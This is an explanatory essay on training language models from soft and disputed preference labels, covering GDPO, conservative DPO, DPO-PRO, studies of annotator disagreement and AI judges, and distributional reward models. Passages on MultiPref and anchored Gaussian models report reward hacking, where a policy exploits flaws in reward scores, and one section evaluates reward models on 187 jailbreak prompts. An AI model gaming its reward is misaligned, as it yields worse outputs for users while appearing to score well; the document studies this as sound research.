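GDPO is named for the weighted geometric average it uses. It replaces the winner's probability π(A) with π(A)^p π(B)^(1−p), and the loser's probability π(B) with π(A)^(1−p) π(B)^p. The difference between their logarithms is the original difference multiplied by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the loss is −log σ((2p − 1)d).

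Suppose the label p is 0.55 and the language model gives ρ = 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85. DPO's factor is 1 − 0.7 = 0.30, and conservative DPO's is 0.55 − 0.7 = −0.15. For GDPO, 2p − 1 is 0.1 and ρ′ is σ(0.085) = 0.52, so the factor is 0.1 × 0.48, or about 0.05. The table also covers other labels, with the same β for all three losses.

| Label for A | DPO (hard label for A) | Conservative DPO | GDPO |
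|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Only conservative DPO treats the label as a target. GDPO uses it as a weight, much as the scaled loss for graded labels does, so any label above 0.5 keeps widening the gap, however wide it is. At large gaps, the weighting reverses. When the gap d is 4, the factor is 0.018 for a label of 1 and 0.040 for a label of 0.55, so the nearly even pair gets the stronger push. Such a pair may seldom reach that gap, because its early pushes are weak.

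GDPO's smaller factors also slow learning, so the paper uses a larger β with it. In one test, DPO worked best with β = 0.1 and GDPO with β = 0.3. At the start of training, when ρ is 0.5 for every pair, GDPO with the larger β pushes 2.7 times as hard as DPO on a pair labelled 0.95, but only 0.3 times as hard on a pair labelled 0.55. The paper calls this implicit filtering of the labels.

### Two readings of 0.5

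Conservative DPO treats a label of 0.5 as a target, so if a model has come to favour A, training weakens that preference. Under GDPO, the model learns nothing from the pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defends this by arguing that 0.5 means the two responses are equally good, so there is no need to balance their probabilities. But a pair can also get a label of 0.5 for other reasons.

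If the responses really are equally good, GDPO's reading is mostly harmless, because the user gets a good reply whichever one the model favours. The target can still help if the model favours one for an irrelevant reason such as length, since the same bias could affect pairs where one response is better.

The target makes more sense when principles conflict or people disagree, because the split is then a fact about the comparison. A model with ρ = 0.9 favours one response without support from the labels. Conservative DPO corrects this with a factor of −0.4, while GDPO doesn't correct it. But even a ρ of 0.5 only means that the model's ratio of A to B matches the reference copy's, so if the reference copy strongly favoured company over privacy, the trained model will too.

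GDPO works better when a 0.5 label reflects the judge's ignorance. In the example of the two doses of medicine, one of them dangerous, suppose the language model has learned from pharmacists' labels on similar questions to favour the safe dose, with ρ = 0.9. A judge with no medical knowledge labels the pair 0.5. Conservative DPO would again apply a factor of −0.4 and weaken a correct preference, whereas GDPO would ignore the label. So neither loss suits every cause of a 0.5, and choosing between them requires knowing why the judge gave that label, which the label itself doesn't record.

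Software for conservative DPO often builds in another assumption, that each pair has a correct hard label but the recorded one may be wrong. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting between 0 and 0.5 for the probability that labels are noisy, and PyTorch has code that applies one such value to every pair. With a value of 0.1, every winner gets a target of 0.9, whether the comparison was open or obvious. The formula is the same as for vote shares, but the amount of softening contains no information about individual pairs. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) distinguishes matching vote shares from smoothing hard labels and from trying to infer a hidden consensus.

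Much of the work on DPO still treats uncertainty as error. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) surveys methods that offset the expected effect of wrong labels, reduce the influence of uncertain pairs, or detect and correct labels that look wrong. Its own method learns a weight for each training example. These approaches make sense if the 40 votes in a 60–40 split are mistakes, but they may remove the minority's view from training if those are honest votes for privacy.

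### Tests of soft-label losses

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports experiments from 2024 with Google's PaLM 2 models. The largest version simulated the soft labels, and the smallest was trained on them. Most of the simulated labels in the standard datasets were between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers built more closely matched pairs of responses and added a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a film. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the trained model's response beat one from the largest PaLM 2 model.

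| Dataset | DPO | Conservative DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Everyday plans, without labels of 0.8 or more | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |

GDPO did best on every dataset, and conservative DPO did worst where middling labels were most common. Yet conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the judge would prefer on the everyday plans. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO learned the preference probabilities accurately, but its most probable action still had a low reward because low-reward actions were common in the training data. The language models generated responses at temperature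 0, which favours the most probable output.

This seems to be a problem with how strongly the scores are applied, not with the soft labels themselves. The toy problem in effect used β = 1. With a small enough β, the same accurate scores would have made a high-reward action the most probable. In the language model tests, the same model simulated the labels and decided which responses won. The tests therefore measure how well each loss produces responses that this model rates highly, not whether the trained model treats open comparisons as open.

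Later tests have had mixed results. *ADPO* (2025) compared hard and soft labels in 12 simulated settings, and hard labels did better in seven. The paper suggests that hard labels are better when noise is extreme, and soft labels when noise is moderate or the test data differ from the training data. But a 7–5 split could easily be chance, and soft labels had their largest advantage, 0.725 to 0.675, in the most severe heavy-noise setting.

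Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, treat the soft label itself as possibly wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, surrounds each label p with a range of values p′ that satisfy

(p′ − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ r,

where r sets how much to distrust the labels. Training then uses whichever end of the range most contradicts the model's current preference. With r = 0.1, a label of 0.55 has a range from 0.39 to 0.71. If the model has ρ = 0.7, training uses 0.39, which gives a factor of −0.31, about twice as strong as conservative DPO's. Every label between about 0.35 and 0.65 has its lowest loss at ρ = 0.5, so the method turns a 60–40 split into an even one.

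To test it, the researchers mixed flipped labels into labels from a reward model. They trained a small model and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the small model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

| Share of labels flipped | DPO win rate | DPO-PRO win rate, three values of r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 40.3% to 43.2% |
| 30% | 36.2% | 33.3% to 35.2% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 28.0% to 29.0% |

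DPO-PRO was ahead only when 60% of the labels were flipped. At that rate, a true label of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the labels usually favour the worse response and a method that learns less from them should do better. A second experiment, on which mothers in a health programme should receive a limited number of calls, was more encouraging. GPT-4o-mini labelled each pair ten times. Without added noise, DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797 on a human-designed measure of success, compared with 5,465 for DPO. Its results in comparisons by an AI judge were mixed.

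The best recent evidence for soft labels comes from human votes. Fang and colleagues used their MultiPref reward models to train a small language model, and scored its responses with a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. When they used the reward model trained on majority labels, quality soon fell. They attribute this to reward hacking, where a language model exploits flaws in the scores. The reward model trained on vote shares avoided this rapid decline, even though it had been less accurate on RewardBench. It also produced smaller score gaps, as the theory predicts. Smaller gaps push the language model away from the reference copy less strongly, so a stronger penalty for moving away might have prevented the decline with majority labels too.

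### What people disagree about, and what models make of it

A vote share is useful only if a reward model can learn to predict similar splits on pairs it hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues examined this in *Diverging Preferences*, along with why people disagree. They used MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Pairs on which annotators disagreed and at least one felt strongly made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

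The researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
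| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements between annotators, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. For example, one underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server. The model introduced itself as a server in one response and displayed a command prompt in the other. Another prompt asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

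The taxonomy supports this conclusion only in part. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and they categorised only contested pairs. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, including many on which annotators agree, so finding such a difference in a contested pair doesn't show that it caused the disagreement. A careless vote on two responses of different lengths could look like a dispute about length. When three of the researchers independently categorised 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed moderately (0.59 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Jha later found that crowdworkers and experts can each agree among themselves and still choose opposite responses, which is stronger evidence that some of the disagreement in MultiPref is systematic.

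Training on every annotator's label amounts to training on vote shares, but it didn't help Zhang and colleagues' reward models distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. The table shows how often a pair with strong opposing preferences had a smaller reward gap than an agreed pair, with 0.5 being chance.

| Bradley-Terry reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
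| Trained on every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |

Keeping all the votes shrank the gaps overall. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability for the favoured response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The models could therefore partly distinguish ties from clear preferences, but they treated new contested pairs more like clear preferences, even though an even split should in theory look like a tie. One likely reason is that responses have to differ noticeably before people can disagree strongly about them, and large differences also produce many of the clear winners. Four votes per pair are also a noisy measure of a split.

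AI judges had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt that allowed ties and recorded how often the judge picked a winner.

| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Had strong opposing preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge also resolved disputes in consistent ways. When people disagreed about whether the model should comply with a request or refuse it, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Between two refusals, one that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that plainly said the model couldn't comply won 22%. On underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. If such a judge labelled training data, a model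 could learn not to ask whether the silent friend is ill, even though asking might be the best response.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendencies in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an AI judge. They used a reward model that predicts a spread of scores to find the 50 most divisive prompts. Of these, 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. In six cases, a model had asked for clarification of an underspecified prompt, and the judge preferred the other response in five of them. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the judge from penalising reasonable policies, but the benchmark would no longer test how models handle open questions.

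### What a miscalibrated judge teaches

An overconfident judge makes the learned gaps too wide, and an underconfident judge makes them too narrow. Suppose one judge reports twice the correct log-odds on every pair and another reports half. The table shows their labels and the gaps a model would learn from them with the soft-label loss.

| True vote share for A | Calibrated judge | Overconfident judge | Underconfident judge |
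|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 (gap 0.41) | 0.69 (gap 0.81) | 0.55 (gap 0.20) |
| 0.90 | 0.90 (gap 2.20) | 0.99 (gap 4.39) | 0.75 (gap 1.10) |

A uniform error like this is easy to correct, because the best language model depends on d and β only through their ratio, d/β. If the judge doubles or halves every gap, doing the same to β cancels the error exactly. Hard labels avoid the problem, since scaling the gaps doesn't change the winner, but they lose the vote shares.

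For GDPO, the error changes how much each pair counts. With a calibrated judge, a pair with a true share of 0.90 starts with four times the weight of a pair with a true share of 0.60. The overconfident judge reduces that ratio to about 2.5, and the underconfident judge raises it to about 5. Overconfidence therefore gives nearly open comparisons more influence relative to clear ones, and underconfidence gives them less. Changing β can't restore the original ratio at the start of training, because it multiplies all the weights equally.

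Many judges' errors don't shrink every gap by the same proportion. Suppose a judge knows the correct share but randomly reports its reverse 10% of the time. For an obvious pair with a share of 0.99, the average label is then 0.89, and the gap falls by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.1. For a nearly open pair with a share of 0.60, the average label is 0.58, and the gap falls by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. A developer who knows the rate of reversal, α, can recover the original share from the average label p as (p − α) / (1 − 2α), but no single change to β will correct both pairs.

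A judge that is equally confident about open and obvious pairs does more serious damage. If it labels both 0.99, both get a gap of 4.6, and any choice of β makes the language model equally cautious about both. Clamping lowers both gaps but leaves them equal, so the developer needs new information about the individual pairs, such as human votes.

Miscalibration also matters when a developer combines labels from several sources. Suppose the helpfulness labels come from human votes and the harmlessness labels from an AI judge, as in Bai and colleagues' work. If the judge is overconfident and doubles the log-odds, a 60–40 question about harmlessness produces the same reward gap as a 69–31 question about helpfulness. The reward model would then tend to favour harmlessness when the two conflict, even though the developer did not intend that. Changing β would not fix this because it affects both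 kinds of label, so the developer would have to recalibrate the judge's labels before combining them.

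## Learning a distribution of scores instead of one score

Distributional preference learning (DPL) trains a reward model to give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. The distribution is wider when people's judgments of the response differ more. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed DPL in 2023 to detect factors that affect the labels but aren't in the reward model's input.

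### Hidden context

They call such an influence hidden context: anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model that learns from it. In their notation, u(a, z) is the utility of response a in context z. The reward model sees a but not z, so the data show it only

p(a, b) = the probability that u(a, z) > u(b, z) for a randomly drawn z,

with ties counting as half.

The definition of hidden context is broad. It covers cases where a rater knows something the model doesn't, where a developer pools labels that raters gave for different objectives, and where raters value different things, in which case the hidden context is the rater's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include irrational and noisy judgment, so a rater's random slip counts too.

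The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises US high school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users have high incomes, most will say no. The paper gives no utilities, but suppose the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to a high-income student, who finds it annoying. Including it is then better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons will favor leaving it out, so an ordinary reward model will score including it 1.39 points lower. With a penalty of β = 0.1 for drifting from the reference copy, the best language model under that score would cut the odds of mentioning the grant by a factor of about a million.

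### Ordinary training ranks by Borda count

With only two responses, the majority's choice gets the higher score. With more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the set:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, c),

where the sum runs over all n responses and p(a, a) is 0.5. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any response any score.

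The proof relies on what happens at the lowest loss, where no small change to any score helps. If v(a) is the learned score of response a, this requires

Σ σ(v(a) − v(c)) = Σ p(a, c) = n × BC(a).

The model's predicted wins for each response must add up to its actual wins. This predicted total is the same function of v(a) for every response, and it increases with v(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The penalty that developers often add on large scores doesn't change the ranking.

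The ranking can contradict both the average utility and the majority's preference. The table gives utilities from one of the paper's proofs for three responses, X, Y and Z.

| Response | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

X has the highest average and beats both Y and Z by 60% to 40%. But Y beats Z by 90% to 10%, which lifts Y's Borda count above X's. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that only 46% of raters prefer X to Y. Soft labels wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes the model learns from the exact vote shares.

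Borda count also rewards dishonest votes. If the 60% who like X best falsely claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and X would come first.

Borda count differs from average utility because it uses only the order in which each context ranks the responses, so a low-income student's 10 points count no more than 1 point would. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response.

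### Why comparisons can't always reveal the average

Two situations with different average utilities can produce identical comparisons, so a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose all raters give Response B about the silent friend a utility of 0 but are split evenly over Response A.

| | Group 1's utility for A | Group 2's utility for A | Average | Raters who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
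| Situation 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Situation 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

A is better on average in the first situation and worse in the second, but the votes split evenly in both. Any algorithm that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both situations, so it gets one wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these numbers to prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Strength grades could distinguish the situations if raters used them consistently, because group 1 would say "much better" in the first and "slightly better" in the second.

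### The two versions of DPL

This theorem also applies to DPL, since it learns from the same comparisons. DPL is meant to show where hidden context may matter. The spread of scores is meant to represent variation across contexts, not the model's uncertainty from having too little data, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If the judge prefers A to B, the loss is

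loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The fraction is 0.5 / 2.06 = 0.24, which gives A a 60% chance of winning.

The categorical version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores from 0 to 1. If P_A(i) is the probability that A gets score i, the loss when the judge prefers A is

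loss = −log Σ P_A(i) P_B(j) w(i, j),

where the sum runs over every pair of scores, and w is 1 if i is higher than j, 0 if it is lower and 0.5 if they are equal. This version can represent a response that some people love and others hate, with high probabilities at both ends of the scale, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak.

To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers borrow r² from regression:

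r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²).

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses. If it is 3 and the average s² is 1, r² is 0.75, so the responses account for 75% of the variation in scores and the other 25% is attributed to hidden context.

### Tests from 2023

The first test used simulated responses, each numbered with a value a from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility was a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss made it either 2a or 0, so the average was still a. But Borda count ranks the response numbered 1 level with the one numbered 0.45, because it loses to every response below 0.8 whenever its utility is 0. An ordinary reward model's scores closely followed Borda count. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the responses above 0.8.

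The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. A reward model trained on both kinds gets no label showing which objective a rater applied. In the original data, however, the prompt gave a clue to the objective, because most harmlessness comparisons had prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. They then trained models based on Llama-2-7B, which is small and old by current standards.

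| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a lower r² when the objectives were mixed. GPT-3.5 matched the original labels on only 63% of pairs when it applied the same objective, but all three datasets included its labels, so labelling errors alone probably don't explain the drop. The individual values are much less informative than the drop, because the estimated share of variation due to hidden context in the same helpfulness data was 11% with one version and 37% with the other. Part of that gap may come from a term in the categorical version's training that rewards spread-out distributions.

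The researchers then tried risk-averse scoring, which ranks responses by a low quantile of their scores instead of the mean. They used the 1% quantile, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33s. In the earlier example, A's score falls from 1 to −3.65 and B's from 0.5 to −0.66, so B now ranks higher.

The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the model agreed with human raters on ordinary requests.

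| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since both DPL models did worse than the ordinary model when their mean scores were used. The improvement came entirely from risk-averse scoring. With it, the categorical version beat the ordinary model by 22 prompts out of 187, and the mean-and-variance version by only nine, which could be chance.

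Penalising disputed responses works well here because a harmful answer is disputed and a refusal is usually safe. It may work less well in the silent friend case, where it could favour a bland response that nobody dislikes over a helpful one that some people dislike.

### Written principles as hidden context

If a developer draws a principle at random for each comparison, as in Constitutional AI, and doesn't pass it to the reward model, the principle is hidden context. The reward model can't infer it from the prompt, because the draw is random. DPL should then learn wide distributions for responses that rate well under some principles and poorly under others.

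Recording the principle would usually be better. The developer's software chooses the principle, so storing it takes almost no extra work. Suppose Response A scores 2 points higher than Response B under a principle about care, 2 higher under one about usefulness and 3 lower under one about privacy, and that judgments under each principle vary from one run to the next with a variance of 1. At best, DPL would learn the total variance, about 6.6. With the principles recorded, the developer could see that about 5.6 of this comes from conflict between principles and 1 from everything else. The developer could also drop a principle or change its weight later without collecting new labels.

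A reward model can use the record by taking the principle as an input. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) similarly makes the reward depend on the individual as well as on the prompt and response. If everyone has the same context, this reduces to an ordinary reward model. One could also train a separate reward model for each principle, but each would have fewer labels to learn from. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons, for example, would give each model only about 11,400 labels.

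Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness could do the same job as DPL when the objective is known. They recommend DPL for context that nobody recorded or could observe, such as differences in how raters read the same instructions. Recording the principle behind a judgment can still leave some context hidden. If a judge applied "care", for example, the record doesn't show whether the judge took that to mean company or restraint. A developer could therefore record the principle and also use DPL. Any remaining spread in the scores would come from vague wording, missing facts, differences between raters or the judge's mistakes.

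### Does a wide distribution mean an ambiguous comparison?

DPL alone can't separate ambiguity from mistakes, because its definition of hidden context includes both. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a rater whose estimates of each response's utility have independent, normally distributed errors. The mean-and-variance version of DPL has exactly this form, so it would fit the rater's errors perfectly, and they would appear as spread in its output even if every comparison had a definite answer. The researchers also say the wide distributions in their simulation could represent either irrationality or unobserved variables.

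Labeling errors can lower r² substantially even when nobody disagrees. Suppose a dataset compares only two responses, whose score distributions have equal spreads, and a judge prefers the better one 99% of the time. Mean-and-variance DPL would give an r² of 0.73. If a fault then reverses 10% of the labels at random, the better response wins 89% of the time and r² falls to 0.43. This drop is about as large as the one from mixing helpfulness and harmlessness.

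*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes the problem more general. It models the log-odds that a labeller prefers A to B as

log-odds = k(v_A − v_B) + η,

where v_A and v_B are the rewards, k is how much attention the labeller pays to them, and η is a default lean towards one response. A label of 0.6 has log-odds of 0.41. That could mean full attention (k = 1), no default lean and a reward gap of 0.41. It could also mean that B is better by 2 points, but the labeller pays half as much attention and leans towards A by 1.41. If k and η can differ from pair to pair, any set of rewards can fit any set of comparisons. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not help. The developer needs restrictions on attention and defaults, for example by assuming that the default depends only on position and then swapping the order.

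Evidence from human disagreement is more encouraging, but it doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained their own distributional reward models on every annotator's label. These models separated contested pairs from agreed pairs better than their standard Bradley-Terry models, which performed at or slightly below chance. AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, was 0.16 higher. This shows that the models can predict disagreement, but not why people disagree. Some of the contested pairs the team examined contained false or broken output, which some annotators may have missed.

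DPL is therefore more useful for finding comparisons to investigate than for classifying them. A developer could take the responses with the widest distributions and run the earlier tests on them, such as asking the same raters again or adding a missing fact.

### Shifts, rescalings and anchors

Fang and colleagues raise a different objection to the mean-and-variance version, which they call a Gaussian reward model. They prove that comparisons alone don't determine its means and standard deviations, much as forced choices don't determine tie mass.

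1. Add any constant b to every mean. The model uses only the difference μ_A − μ_B, so b cancels.
2. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c. The numerator becomes c(μ_A − μ_B) and the denominator becomes √(c²s_A² + c²s_B²), which is c√(s_A² + s_B²). The two factors of c cancel.

Every predicted probability stays the same, so no number of comparisons can determine b or c. A Bradley-Terry model fixes the amount of noise in advance, so only b remains undetermined.

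Adding b and multiplying by c don't change DPL's r² values or jailbreak rates from 2023. Adding b doesn't affect any variance, and multiplying by c multiplies both the variance of the means and the average s² by c², which cancels in r². A response's 1% quantile changes from μ − 2.33s to c(μ − 2.33s) + b, so the ranking stays the same.

Other uses of the spread depend on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. A developer can't flag every response with a standard deviation above 1, or compare raw spreads from two separately trained models. Penalising the variance instead of using a quantile is also unsafe, because rescaling can change the ranking. In the earlier example, A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while B has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. Under the penalised score μ − 0.1s², A scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.48. If all four numbers double, B scores higher, by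 0.90 to 0.40, although the model's predictions stay the same.

#### When each prompt has its own comparisons

The objection is more serious for language models, because raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the constants b and c can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. Suppose two prompts each have responses with means of −1 and 1, and every standard deviation is 1. The r² for all four responses is 0.5. Adding 4 to both means for one prompt raises r² to 0.83 without changing the ranking by quantile within either prompt. Calculating r² separately for each prompt and then averaging would avoid this problem.

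With only two responses to a prompt, even the quantile ranking is uncertain. Swapping the standard deviations of A and B leaves √(s_A² + s_B²) unchanged, so A still has a 60% chance of winning. But A's 1% quantile rises to −0.16 and B's falls to −4.15, which reverses the risk-averse ranking. This swap isn't one of the changes in Fang and colleagues' proof, and comparisons with more responses could rule it out. Without them, the comparison doesn't identify the disputed response, so the model has to infer it from similar responses to other prompts. The jailbreak results suggest that it may often infer correctly.

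A related weakness of the categorical version is that its loss depends only on which of two scores is higher. Replacing the ten evenly spaced scores with any other increasing sequence would therefore leave every prediction and the ranking by quantile unchanged, but it would change r² and could change the ranking by mean.

#### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to collect two extra labels for each response: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, τ₁, and whether it exceeds a high one, τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

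s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂),  μ = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and Response A passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s is 2 and μ is 1. The thresholds fix the zero point and the unit of the scale, so b and c are no longer free.

In their experiments, the researchers used models instead of people to produce the anchor labels. They scored each response with Skywork, an existing reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judge, and checked whether the score passed each threshold. They trained the new reward model on these labels and the annotators' vote shares together. The table shows the accuracy of models based on Llama-3.2-3B.

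| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Gaussian, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, learning a distribution of scores brought little or no benefit over the Bradley-Terry model. Adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench by several points, but the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref was still more accurate on PPE-P. The anchors also weakened a strong correlation between the learned means and standard deviations.

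The anchored models also did better when the researchers used the reward models to train a small language model. The Gaussian model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, while the anchored models stayed stable. Ranking by a lower quantile also helped when the researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score. Both tests again used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality.

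These results don't show that the anchors worked by fixing the scale, because each anchor label also gives the new model a stronger model's judgment of the response, which could improve accuracy by itself. Separating the two effects would require a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra information, which the main comparison doesn't include.

It is also unclear what the anchored spread measures. The formula needs the probability that a response passes each threshold across different raters or contexts, but Skywork gives each response one score, so the response either passes or fails each threshold. The new model learns intermediate probabilities only because it can't predict Skywork's score exactly, so its spread may partly reflect that difficulty instead of human disagreement. Asking several people whether each response is good, acceptable or bad would come closer to the theory.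 Anchors can fix the scale, but people's mistakes would still widen the spread, and the spread alone wouldn't show how much came from ambiguity and how much from error.

### Scores that belong to the same person

DPL also discards information about which scores come from the same annotator. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) calls this a failure to account for persistent annotator identity. Suppose two groups of users, equal in size, value three pieces of advice as follows.

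| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice J | 1 | 0 |
| Advice K | 1 | 0 |
| Advice L | 0 | 1 |

At best, DPL would learn that each piece of advice is worth 1 to half the users and 0 to the other half. Those distributions wouldn't show that giving J and K would give group 1 two points and group 2 none, while giving K and L would serve both groups equally.

The researchers concede that this is "not an issue" when a model produces a single response and the developer only needs to know how risky that response is, which is common in language model training. It matters when a model gives one user a series of responses or takes a series of actions.

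That concession seems slightly too generous, because DPL also ignores shared identity while it learns. Its loss treats the scores of A and B as independent draws, although the same rater judges both. In the small-improvement test from earlier, A+ is Response A plus an offer of soup. Suppose 97% of raters prefer A+ to A, but both versions split raters evenly against B. In the mean-and-variance version, an even split requires equal means, so A and A+ must both have the same mean as B, and A+ can't beat A. The categorical version can fit these three labels by giving B all the spread. It fails if B also has an improved version, B+, that nearly everyone prefers to B but that splits raters evenly against A and A+. DPL therefore can't represent the comparisons that best reveal that two responses have different merits.

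#### Learning several reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each of which could belong to one group. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), starts with many random candidates and puts the recorded preferences in a random order. It goes through the preferences one at a time and keeps only the candidates that agree with each, skipping any preference that would eliminate them all. It repeats this with new random orders and slightly alters the remaining candidates, which produces a varied set. In a simple navigation task where one group preferred the top door and the other the bottom one, POPL found a good policy for each group without data on who belonged to which group.

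Keeping identities together brought no clear advantage on the jailbreak test, where each prompt gets one response. POPL's jailbreak rate was 17.6% when it averaged over its reward functions and 15.0% when it used their 10% quantile. Risk-averse categorical DPL had a rate of 13.4%, with similar helpfulness accuracy.

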